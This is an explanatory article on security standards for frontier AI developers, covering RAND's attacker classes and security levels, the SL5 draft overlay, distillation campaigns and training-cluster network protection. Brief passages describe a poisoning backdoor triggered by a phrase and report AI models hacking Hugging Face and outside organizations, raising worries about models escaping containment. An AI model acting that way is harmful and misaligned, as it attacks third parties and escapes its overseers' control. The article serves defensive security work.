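# Voluntary physical and cybersecurity standards for frontier AI developers and their suppliers

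## What is protected, and what a voluntary standard is

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. Its most valuable asset is the file containing a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that encode what the model has learned. Computers adjust these numbers during training until the model can write, reason and program. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model. Criminals, rival firms and foreign states therefore have reason to steal the weights, and some also have reason to damage them or stop the developer from finishing the model.

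A voluntary security standard is a published set of requirements that a developer or one of its suppliers may choose to meet. No finished standard covers everything a frontier model depends on. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the highest of five security levels, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware purchases.

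### From the chip factory to the public

The frontier AI supply chain is everything a frontier model depends on: chips, servers, buildings, power, networks, software, data and staff. Its boundaries are debatable. In *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) also includes raw materials and manufacturing capacity, and warns that a very broad definition makes it hard to set priorities, while a very narrow one misses real risks.

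OpenAI's data center campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example of the supply chain because outsiders have documented it closely. The chain starts with NVIDIA, which designs the chips but has other companies manufacture them. In the *Business* section of its fiscal 2026 annual report, NVIDIA names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of memory. These suppliers buy most of the raw materials themselves, so NVIDIA's direct control decreases quickly beyond the first tier of suppliers.

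Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and package the products. Most of NVIDIA's supply chain is in Asia, but some of it is moving. NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth* describes a new 324,000-square-foot Wistron plant in Texas that makes processor modules for AI servers.

Control of the data center is also divided. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* names Lancium as the owner of the land and Crusoe as the developer of the campus, in partnership with Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, reports in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the facility, and that OpenAI uses the chips. A security guard, a technician who replaces a failed chip and an engineer who starts a training run may well work for three different employers. Epoch AI estimated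 in November 2026 that the site had computing power equal to about a million H100s (an earlier NVIDIA chip used as a unit of measure), 824 megawatts of power for the computers, and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The electricity comes from gas generators on the site and from the public grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

The developer takes charge once training begins. Its staff choose the data, write the code and monitor the run, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. But Brackett points out that nearly every AI system, including commercial frontier models, relies on open-source libraries, which outside programmers write and maintain.

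Most of the people who direct the run work in offices, often in cities far from the data center, and reach the machines over a network. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft, said in the talk *Security* that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert. Some weights were still on researchers' own laptops at the time of the talk, though Thiergart expected companies to cut back on this.

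At the end of the chain, the developer offers the finished model to the public through an app or a programming interface, often on a cloud company's computers. Customers send questions and receive answers without ever receiving the weights, but the answers are also worth stealing.

### Four assets and three goals

The first asset is the weights, and the second is the checkpoint, a copy of the model that the training system saves at intervals so that work can resume after a failure. A checkpoint from late in a training run may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, and a long run produces many checkpoints to guard.

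Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, whether they are in code, in documents or in people's heads. Thiergart considers them much harder to secure than weights, because a secret can be just a couple of lines of code. Limiting outgoing network traffic can slow the theft of a very large file, but it does nothing to protect a secret that an employee can memorize. The remaining asset is training data, which is the text, images, code and other material a model learns from. The greater worry with training data is often what an attacker might add to it, rather than what they might steal.

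The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, has a slightly broader scope. It counts a model's inputs and outputs among the critical assets, because an attacker can use inputs to corrupt a model and a rival can learn from outputs how to imitate it. The draft applies the strictest protection only to "covered models", those that pass a capability threshold the developer itself sets.

Security engineers describe the protection of any such asset with three goals.

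**Confidentiality** means that only authorized people can obtain the asset. Distillation attacks breach it by collecting huge numbers of a model's answers and training another model on them. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used such attacks on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These attacks don't require access to the weights, so a standard that protects only the weights would not prevent them.

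**Integrity** means that nobody can change the asset without authority. An attacker could violate it by planting documents in the training data that make the model write faulty code when a certain phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. The model would then differ from the one the developer meant to build, even though the developer still had it and nobody else had a copy.

**Availability** means that the owner can use the asset when they need it. If someone disables the cooling system, the chips must shut down and the run halts. Thiergart argues that this kind of harm will matter more as AI systems take over AI research, because a developer that loses weeks at that point might never catch up. The same talk describes a slower, hard-to-detect form of sabotage that makes a developer's systems perform worse and use more resources. This sabotage compromises the systems' integrity, but its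 effect is a loss of availability, and backups help little if they already contain the fault.

Each step of the chain is exposed in all three ways:

| Step | What someone could steal | What someone could alter | What someone could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Chip designs | Circuits, or firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) | Supply of wafers or memory |
| Server maker | Board designs, signing keys for firmware | Components, before delivery | Shipments |
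| Data center | Weights and checkpoints in storage | Servers, cabling, cooling controls | Power and cooling |
| Training run | Checkpoints, training code | Training data, software libraries, weights | The run itself |
| Staff offices | Algorithmic insights, passwords | Code that staff submit | Staff access to the machines |
| Public service | Abilities, through distillation | The model's behavior, through hostile inputs | Service to customers |

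### What a standard consists of

A standard has to turn these worries into requirements that someone can check. Each requirement is called a control, such as "two people must approve this action". A usable standard also states which systems it applies to, the purpose of each control, and how assessors can test whether an organization has met it.

Four kinds of document often go by the name of "standard", and they do different work.

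A catalog is a collection of controls from which organizations choose according to the risks they face. Each control specifies what an organization must achieve but mostly leaves open how. The best-known catalog in the United States is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It has 20 families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk management. Companion volumes provide ready-made selections of controls and methods for assessing them.

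An overlay adapts a catalog of controls to a special setting by adding to the controls or tightening them. The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organizations already use that catalog and so would have less new work to do, and because an overlay shows what is different about frontier AI.

A certification is an outside assessor's statement that an organization met a standard at the time of the assessment. Its value depends on what that standard requires. NVIDIA reports that its manufacturing suppliers hold International Organization for Standardization certifications in areas such as fabrication, quality control, reliability and testing. A buyer worried about tampered chips would want to know whether any of these certifications covers deliberate sabotage as well as ordinary defects.

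A company's own policy is the loosest of the four. The developer writes it, decides whether it has complied, and can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The policy can still be strict, and the developer can adopt or revise it faster than any standards body could, but different companies' policies are hard to compare.

### One control, before and after

The control AC-3(2) shows how a catalog and an overlay fit together. "AC" stands for the access control family, "3" for the control on enforcing access rules, and "(2)" for an enhancement, which is an optional strengthening of that control. An organization that selects the enhancement must also carry out the base control. In NIST's catalog, the enhancement is a single sentence that requires dual authorization for certain privileged commands or other actions, with a blank where the organization lists them.

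Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an action before it happens, which reduces the danger from a single dishonest employee. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and reminds organizations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public.

The blank lets very different organizations use the same sentence. A bank might write in "transfers above a set amount", and an AI developer might write in "copying model weights out of storage". Once the organization has filled the blank, its words become part of the control, and NIST has assessors judge the organization against the completed sentence. A developer that wrote in something trivial could therefore pass the assessment even if one engineer could still copy the weights alone.

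Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's sentence and add guidance below it. Developers should concentrate on operations that involve covered models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must be a "SenL-5 custodian", someone who has passed the strictest of the draft's five tiers of vetting and monitoring. Technology must also enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorized engineers who are not custodians could therefore approve a transfer of weights under the NIST text but not under the overlay.

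The draft overlay still leaves each developer to write its own list of actions that require two people. It is more specific about access vestibules, which are small entry rooms with interlocking doors. NIST's control does not specify where to put them, but the draft overlay requires them at every entry to and exit from the rooms where staff handle protected information. An assessor can check that requirement against a floor plan, while checking a developer's list of actions takes judgment.

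NIST allows one organization to "inherit" a control that another carries out, as a developer might rely on a data center operator's fences and guards. But it warns that two controls with the same label may have different values in their blanks. At a site with split ownership, such as Abilene, a developer would have to read what its landlord and the owner of its chips had written in those blanks.

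### What "voluntary" means

A standard is voluntary for a company when no law obliges the company to follow it. The same text can be voluntary for one organization and compulsory for another. Federal information systems must use SP 800-53 controls, including systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, while NIST merely encourages private companies to consider them. A voluntary standard can also come to bind a company that never faced a legal duty to adopt it:

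- **Contracts.** A customer or business partner can write the standard into an agreement, after which ignoring it is a breach.
- **Government purchasing.** NIST wrote a related set of requirements, SP 800-171, for agencies to put into agreements with outside organizations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information.
- **Insurance.** An insurer can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a company lacks certain controls.
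- **Courts.** After a breach, a claimant can cite a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

All four depend on someone other than the developer caring enough to ask. The first two put little pressure on a developer that trains a model for its own research, with no customer or agency involved.

### Closed and open models

Most of this concerns closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Open weights can't be stolen because anyone may download them, so Thiergart sets open-weight models aside as "a whole other situation". Brackett notes that American frontier developers release open models alongside their closed flagships.

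Developers of open-weight models also have much to protect. Until release, their weights are as secret as those of a closed model. Attackers can poison their training data or replace the published file with an altered one, and these developers get chips and software from many of the same suppliers as closed developers. Release adds a further risk, because users can change the model in ways that a closed model does not permit. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes that point in its headline, and Brackett wants risk assessments to continue through later training, deployment and maintenance instead of ending at release. A standard would offer these developers a great deal on integrity and supplier security, though little on secrecy once the weights are published.

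## Attackers and the five security levels

How strict a control has to be depends on who is trying to get past it. An access vestibule may delay a thief with a copied badge, but it does little against a foreign agency whose own agent has been hired as a guard. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit US research organization RAND (2024), provides the scale that people in AI security commonly use to compare attackers with defenses. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker class with the same number.

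RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out poisoned training data and attacks on a model's integrity or availability, so a developer that followed all its advice would still need further protection against sabotage. It chose weights partly because they are practical to defend, since the file can be terabytes in size and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. A stolen model is also cheap to run. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

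### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others included national security officials, people from the security industry and insider-threat specialists. RAND asked them how feasible various attacks were, showed them draft scores, took corrections, and then held workshops where experts debated the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the final scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion and are not true averages. RAND overruled anyone who called an attack impossible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

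The attacker classes go by the name of "operational capacity", or OC:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
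| OC4 | State agencies, in a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3. A disgruntled researcher lacks the category's million-dollar budget and ten-person team, but already has a working password. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defenses only partly overlap.

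The budgets also leave out what an attacker already has. OC4's $10 million comes to $100,000 per person for a year, which would barely cover salaries. In this class, the attacker is a state that has already paid for its hacking tools and can intercept communications and protect its people from prosecution. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. OC5's budget of $1 billion for one theft is more plausible given the scale of state cyber programs. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and the FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

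RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. It included an attack if there was a known real-world case, if several experts said that secret cases exist, or if most of those who commented thought it was new but likely. The vectors fall into nine categories. The table gives one example from each, with RAND's score for every attacker class.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
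|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Flaws in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defenses (3) | Finding a less protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
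| AI-specific attacks (5) | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with equipment or services the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80 percent. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary defenses, about SL1.

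Some attacks take little money or skill. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and amateurs have roughly even odds of tricking an employee. Other attacks are limited to states, such as placing an agent through the hiring process, putting pressure on the organization, or storming the building. RAND counts about a dozen of these state-only attacks in its overview but eight in its discussion, and nine vectors in its table score 1 for every attacker below OC4 and higher for a state.

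The cutoff is a more serious weakness. RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", yet that score allows for a one-in-five chance of success. At those odds, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the defender, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the total risk. Still, a developer with many enemies should be wary of treating a score of 1 as safe.

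### From SL1 to SL5

RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack the measure prevents. Each level also includes all the measures required at the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs. It consists of measures a competent company already has, such as a second proof of identity at login, regular software updates and a log of who opened sensitive files. A modern cloud provider supplies many of these to its customers. RAND advises companies at SL1 not to write their own security tools, since they would probably introduce more flaws than they fixed.

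The attackers at SL2 are lone professionals and capable groups that are not trying very hard. The developer must keep weights only on servers, never on local devices, and must have outsiders review its security. Guards at the data center admit only authorized people. If researchers still had weights on their laptops in 2025, as Thiergart said, their employers had not reached SL2 for those models. SL2 also does not address insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks remaining at that level.

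SL3 is designed to protect against both insiders and crime syndicates. Anyone designing a system to meet it must assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. Staff may therefore work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tries to break in. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

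At SL4 the attacker is a state agency conducting a routine operation, and RAND no longer relies on software for the most critical protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight storage. Confidential computing, a hardware protection, keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator even while the machine is processing it. The developer vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and maintains four independent layers of security. These measures considerably reduce productivity and convenience.

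SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, nobody enters the protected area unsupervised, and the number of independent security layers rises to eight. Security comes before keeping the service running, so an engineer may not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. It also made an exception for models in production use, which need a connection to customers. This is a large exception because it covers the models that earn developers money, and RAND called for new specialized hardware to protect them.

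The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They did agree on the value of confidential computing and well-built basic infrastructure.

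RAND presented its lists as starting points, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so assigning a company a level is a judgment rather than the result of an official test. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same assessments as placing both below SL3. The difference matters because a company just below SL3 may not reliably keep out criminals or its own disgruntled staff. On either account, neither company could count on stopping a capable state. The evidence is thin because it rests on unnamed sources, but it fits RAND's view that the upper levels would take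 years of preparation.

### The SL5 Task Force and its draft

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, is working to turn the highest level into something a developer could build. According to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, it was founded in March 2025. Its technical track has 100 people, they write, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators, and is advised by a separate group of industry security leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The task force began inside a nonprofit. According to MATS, a research training program, Thiergart now runs a separate laboratory, Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data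 centers in coordination with frontier developers.

The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026. The team updated it on June 4, 2026 but kept the version number, and expects to refine it considerably. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in ten families in the June revision.

Version 0.1 is limited in scope because the task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not to operate at SL5 today. It wants frontier AI infrastructure to be capable of this by 2028 or 2029. A company can change its login rules in a few weeks, but it cannot rebuild a data center, replace its chips, or vet and train a new workforce in six months. Version 0.1 therefore mainly covers facilities, hardware and staff, and leaves the quicker measures for later. A developer that met all 43 controls would still need those quicker measures to reach SL5.

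SL5 is meant to protect against RAND's OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. RAND defined SL5 as protection that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". Thiergart and colleagues define it slightly differently, as protection that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, dropping "claimed" and "most". An assessor would have to decide which definition to test against.

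The schedule may be too slow even if everything goes to plan. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have automated much of AI research. Thiergart expects sabotage to do the most damage in that period.

### What attackers have taken so far

Intruders have stolen secrets from companies that now build frontier models. RAND cites Operation Aurora, an attack reported in 2010 in which hackers used targeted phishing emails to reach trade secrets at Google and other US companies. In March 2022, Microsoft confirmed that the group Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code. Neither case is known to have involved the weights of a frontier model, but both show, as RAND argues, that large security budgets do not reliably keep intruders out.

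Weights have also leaked without a break-in. RAND counts one permanent leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and arguably a second. The models came from Meta, in March 2023, and the French developer Mistral, in January 2024. Both companies had already given the files to outsiders, Meta to approved researchers and Mistral to an early customer, and someone posted a copy online. Better security at the companies' own data centers would not have prevented this, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well developers resist break-ins, though they are a good reason to count and track copies.

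A 2026 test is more informative on that point. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This was security testing rather than theft, but a hostile group with the same tools might have found the same way in.

Distillation has produced the largest numbers and the most disputed claims. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down the company's figures:

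| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What they targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning by AI agents, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, coordination of tools |

The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could legitimately produce that many, which helps explain why such a campaign is hard to detect by examining accounts one at a time.

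These were one company's allegations about its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported them as such and asked where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. The case became stronger in September, when the NSA, FBI and CISA issued their warning about six Chinese firms. An official warning is stronger evidence than a competitor's complaint, though it is not a court's finding, and this one concerns copying a model's abilities rather than stealing its weight file.

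RAND's experts seem to have underrated distillation. They gave it a score of 2 for OC3, the class that includes industrial espionage, which means a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. But they defined success as getting close to the original weights, and a rival can profit from far less than that.

None of these incidents is a proven theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intrusions by capable groups commonly go undiscovered for years. If a state copied a model's weights, the developer would still have its own copy and might not notice the theft.

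### Cheaper attacks in 2026

RAND described its attackers in terms of people, months and dollars as of 2024. In 2026, AI models began to do part of the work. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July. Days later, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked outside organizations three times (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*). Together with the Hacktron test, these cases are good evidence that AI can carry out real intrusions against technology companies, but they don't show how much money it saves attackers.

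An OC3 operation takes ten professionals several months and up to $1 million. By a rough calculation, if AI agents did nine-tenths of the work, one professional could run the operation for perhaps $100,000 plus the cost of computing, which is beyond an OC2 budget but much closer to it. In RAND's table, the score for finding and using an unknown software flaw rises from 2 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. An attacker who moved from OC2 to OC3 without adding people would therefore raise their chance of success from 20 to 40 percent to 60 to 80 percent.

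AI also makes it cheap to try again, which undermines the idea that an attack with a one-in-five chance is infeasible.

AI may help attackers write a convincing message to an employee or search code for flaws, but it can't give a criminal gang legal protection, a wiretap on a telephone network or an armed team. The scores for hacking should therefore change sooner than the scores for physical attacks. RAND anticipated some of this when it marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, which now looks like an oversight.

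The attacker definitions are out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the scale to research know-how, reprints the five attacker classes with the same staff and budgets as in 2024. A developer that builds to SL3 based on those figures may be preparing for what criminals could do two years ago. A standard would stay accurate for longer if it described what the attacker can do, for instance "can find new flaws in any widely used software", and left out the budget. Defenders get cheaper tools as well, and a developer can hire testers like Hacktron's before an attacker arrives. Whether that restores the balance depends on how quickly the developer fixes the flaws they find.

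The break-in at Hugging Face also exposes a gap in RAND's five classes of attacker, because no person in any of them was behind it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reports that the incident led to calls for new regulation and other ways of testing frontier models. A model inside a developer's network has legitimate access, as an insider does, but unlike an employee it has no salary, cannot be bribed and has no references to check. The nearest class is OC3, which RAND defined with employees in mind.

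### Whether SL5 can work

The most damaging criticism of SL5 is that no set of measures would protect the weights for years from a state that had made stealing them a top priority. Some of RAND's own interviewees said this. Skeptics add that developers will never accept the isolation and supply chain requirements, and will adopt weaker measures and call them equivalent. RAND's wording gives this concern some support, because the same list requires a "completely isolated network" and limits that network's external connections, which implies that it has some. A model also has to be used to be worth anything, and each use gives attackers a potential way in.

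The task force has a more modest aim. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* describes it as raising the probability that developers are protected against state attacks by 2028, partly to "buy time" for research on keeping AI systems under human control. On this view, SL5 doesn't have to be impenetrable as long as it makes theft slower, more expensive and more likely to fail.

RAND's estimates give that reply some support. If a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, a defense that defeats standard operations forces it to choose its targets. It might still choose a frontier developer, but it would have to give up another target. Even a year's delay could matter when a stolen model soon falls behind the newest one.

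The skeptics are probably right that nobody can promise safety against OC5, and RAND, which defined SL5 cautiously, never promised it. They are less persuasive in treating this as a reason not to try, since most attackers are not OC5. Neither side can say how long SL5 would delay an attacker. RAND scored its attacks against a company with ordinary defenses and never repeated the exercise for one that had reached SL5.

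## Protecting model weights inside the data center network

RAND's SL5 calls for a network with no outside connection, but a network that trains a frontier model is unusually hard to isolate. Thousands of chips constantly exchange data about the model, researchers want to run new code on them every day, and the system keeps saving new copies of the weights. A standard for this network has to specify where the weights may go, which programs may read them, and how much data may leave the network.

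### How a training cluster differs from an ordinary data center

In an ordinary data center, a firewall sits between the servers and the outside world and can examine each message that passes between them. Engineers call these messages north-south traffic. East-west traffic runs between machines inside the data center, and companies often place more firewalls there so that an intruder in one group of machines can't easily reach another.

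Most traffic in a training cluster is east-west, meaning it moves between machines inside the data center. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers spread the weights and the training data across thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. In each training step, the accelerators calculate how the weights should change to fit their share of the data. They combine these corrections, called gradients, then update the weights and begin the next step. Because the accelerators have to wait for one another, a single slow connection can hold up the whole cluster.

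The draft NIST publication *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes networks that carry traffic in very short bursts and must serve tens of thousands of accelerators. Many of these networks use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's operating system. Security software that runs in that operating system therefore never handles the data.

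The traffic is too fast for the usual alternative, which is to put an inspection device in its path. Human Infrastructure, a trade newsletter, describes a Broadcom switch chip that carries 102.4 terabits per second. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, could pass through that chip in about a sixth of a second.

Model weights are easier to steal from checkpoints than from the fast network. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failed machine can halt a run lasting several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints often. A 90-day run that saved one every hour would write 2,160 of them, although operators normally delete most. Each one is kept in shared storage as ordinary data that anyone with the right access can copy.

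Guo and Tomlinson recommend "dynamic replay" for reliability, but it could also help protect model weights. After a failure, the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of the step, so the run does not have to return to its last checkpoint. A developer that trusted this method could save fewer checkpoints and would then have fewer copies of the weights to guard.

### What existing standards miss

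Security standards written for office networks and cloud services say little about any of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, compared the most widely used ones with the needs of a training cluster. Besides NIST's SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, they include:

- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general list of security outcomes for any organization
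- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which deals with the wider harms AI systems can cause
- ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for running an information security program
- SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company's controls
- the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices, which list controls for cloud services and AI

The main finding is that none of the commonly used standards was designed for AI training. The foundation considers many of their controls essential in the settings they were written for, but the standards rely on assumptions that do not always hold in AI training. For example, a requirement to inspect traffic between parts of a network can only be met where there is a point at which to inspect it, and the fast network between accelerators has no such point.

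Checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model, are another gap. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards don't adequately cover who may read or change them. The standards also lack agreed terms for events such as weight theft or the poisoning of a training run, so two companies could report the same kind of attack in ways that nobody could compare.

Responding to an attack is also harder, because stopping a cluster wastes expensive computing time. The Abilene campus's $31.2 billion capital cost comes to about $17 million a day over five years, so a security team would want strong evidence before halting a run to investigate. The other gaps are in cluster management systems, in hardware and firmware from a few suppliers, and in physical security, including the faint signals that equipment gives off.

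Until there is a standard for AI data centers, the foundation advises developers to start from an existing catalog of controls and add an overlay. It suggests NIST's high-impact baseline, a selection of SP 800-53 controls for systems whose failure would do severe harm. It then advises developers to record where an ordinary control doesn't fit the accelerator network and what they do instead. It also recommends that they treat checkpoint storage as one of their most sensitive systems, isolate the management network, and prepare plans for AI-specific incidents.

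This is sensible advice, and the SL5 draft takes the same overlay approach. But the analysis covers only data centers with one owner and one user, where the company that needs a control can also install it. At Abilene, one company would often need a control that a different company would have to install. The foundation chose the simpler case and acknowledges that other ownership arrangements complicate the problem. It also reviewed documents rather than working data centers, so its findings are good evidence about the standards but not about how well any developer protects its weights.

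### NIST's draft for AI data centers

NIST has started to fill the gap by adapting its work on high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. Its SP 800-223, published in 2024, divides a supercomputer into four zones and analyzes the threats to them. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata et al., 2025), a draft numbered SP 800-234, then adapts 60 controls to these machines. It builds on NIST's moderate baseline, a level below the one the Foundation for American Innovation recommends. That baseline may suit a university supercomputer, but it is too low a starting point for a frontier developer facing state-backed attackers.

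The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, released in July 2026 as SP 800-239, applies the four zones to AI data centers:

| Zone | What it does | What is different for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trains and runs models | Densely packed accelerators with very fast links between them |
| Data storage | Holds training data, checkpoints and models | Far more data, some of it exchanged with outside systems |
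| Access | Connects users, administrators and outside data sources | An "AI gateway" receives customers' requests and filters what goes in and out |
| Management | Configures and monitors the other zones | More logging and closer watch for unusual activity |

The access zone is the most exposed. A scientific supercomputer might serve a few thousand known researchers, while an AI gateway may take requests from anyone with an account. Attackers attempting distillation send legitimate-looking prompts through this gateway. Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend logging every prompt with its response and using AI to screen prompts before they reach the model.

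Their list of threats and challenges has 14 headings. Many would apply to any large computing site, including insiders, tampered supplies, attempts to overload the service, firmware weaknesses and the difficulty of proving compliance with privacy law. Others are more specific to AI, such as hostile prompts, poor or poisoned training data, and accelerator flaws that could let one customer read data left behind by another.

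Silent data corruption is a less familiar threat, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. It happens by accident, and Guo and Tomlinson treat it mainly as a reliability problem. But it also makes sabotage harder to detect, because a developer whose training run is going badly may blame a defective chip before suspecting an attack.

Guo and Tomlinson also discuss shared data centers, which the Foundation for American Innovation left out. Customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants to keep hostile code off its machines, but none of the three can fully check the others. Guo and Tomlinson call this a "trust dilemma" and mainly look to confidential computing to resolve it.

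Guo and Tomlinson recommend that, besides protecting the access zone, an operator should monitor the whole system, require human approval for critical actions such as releasing a model, make the workflow fault-tolerant, and design security in from the start. They also recommend "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They don't explain how to do that for accelerators that write directly into one another's memory thousands of times a minute.

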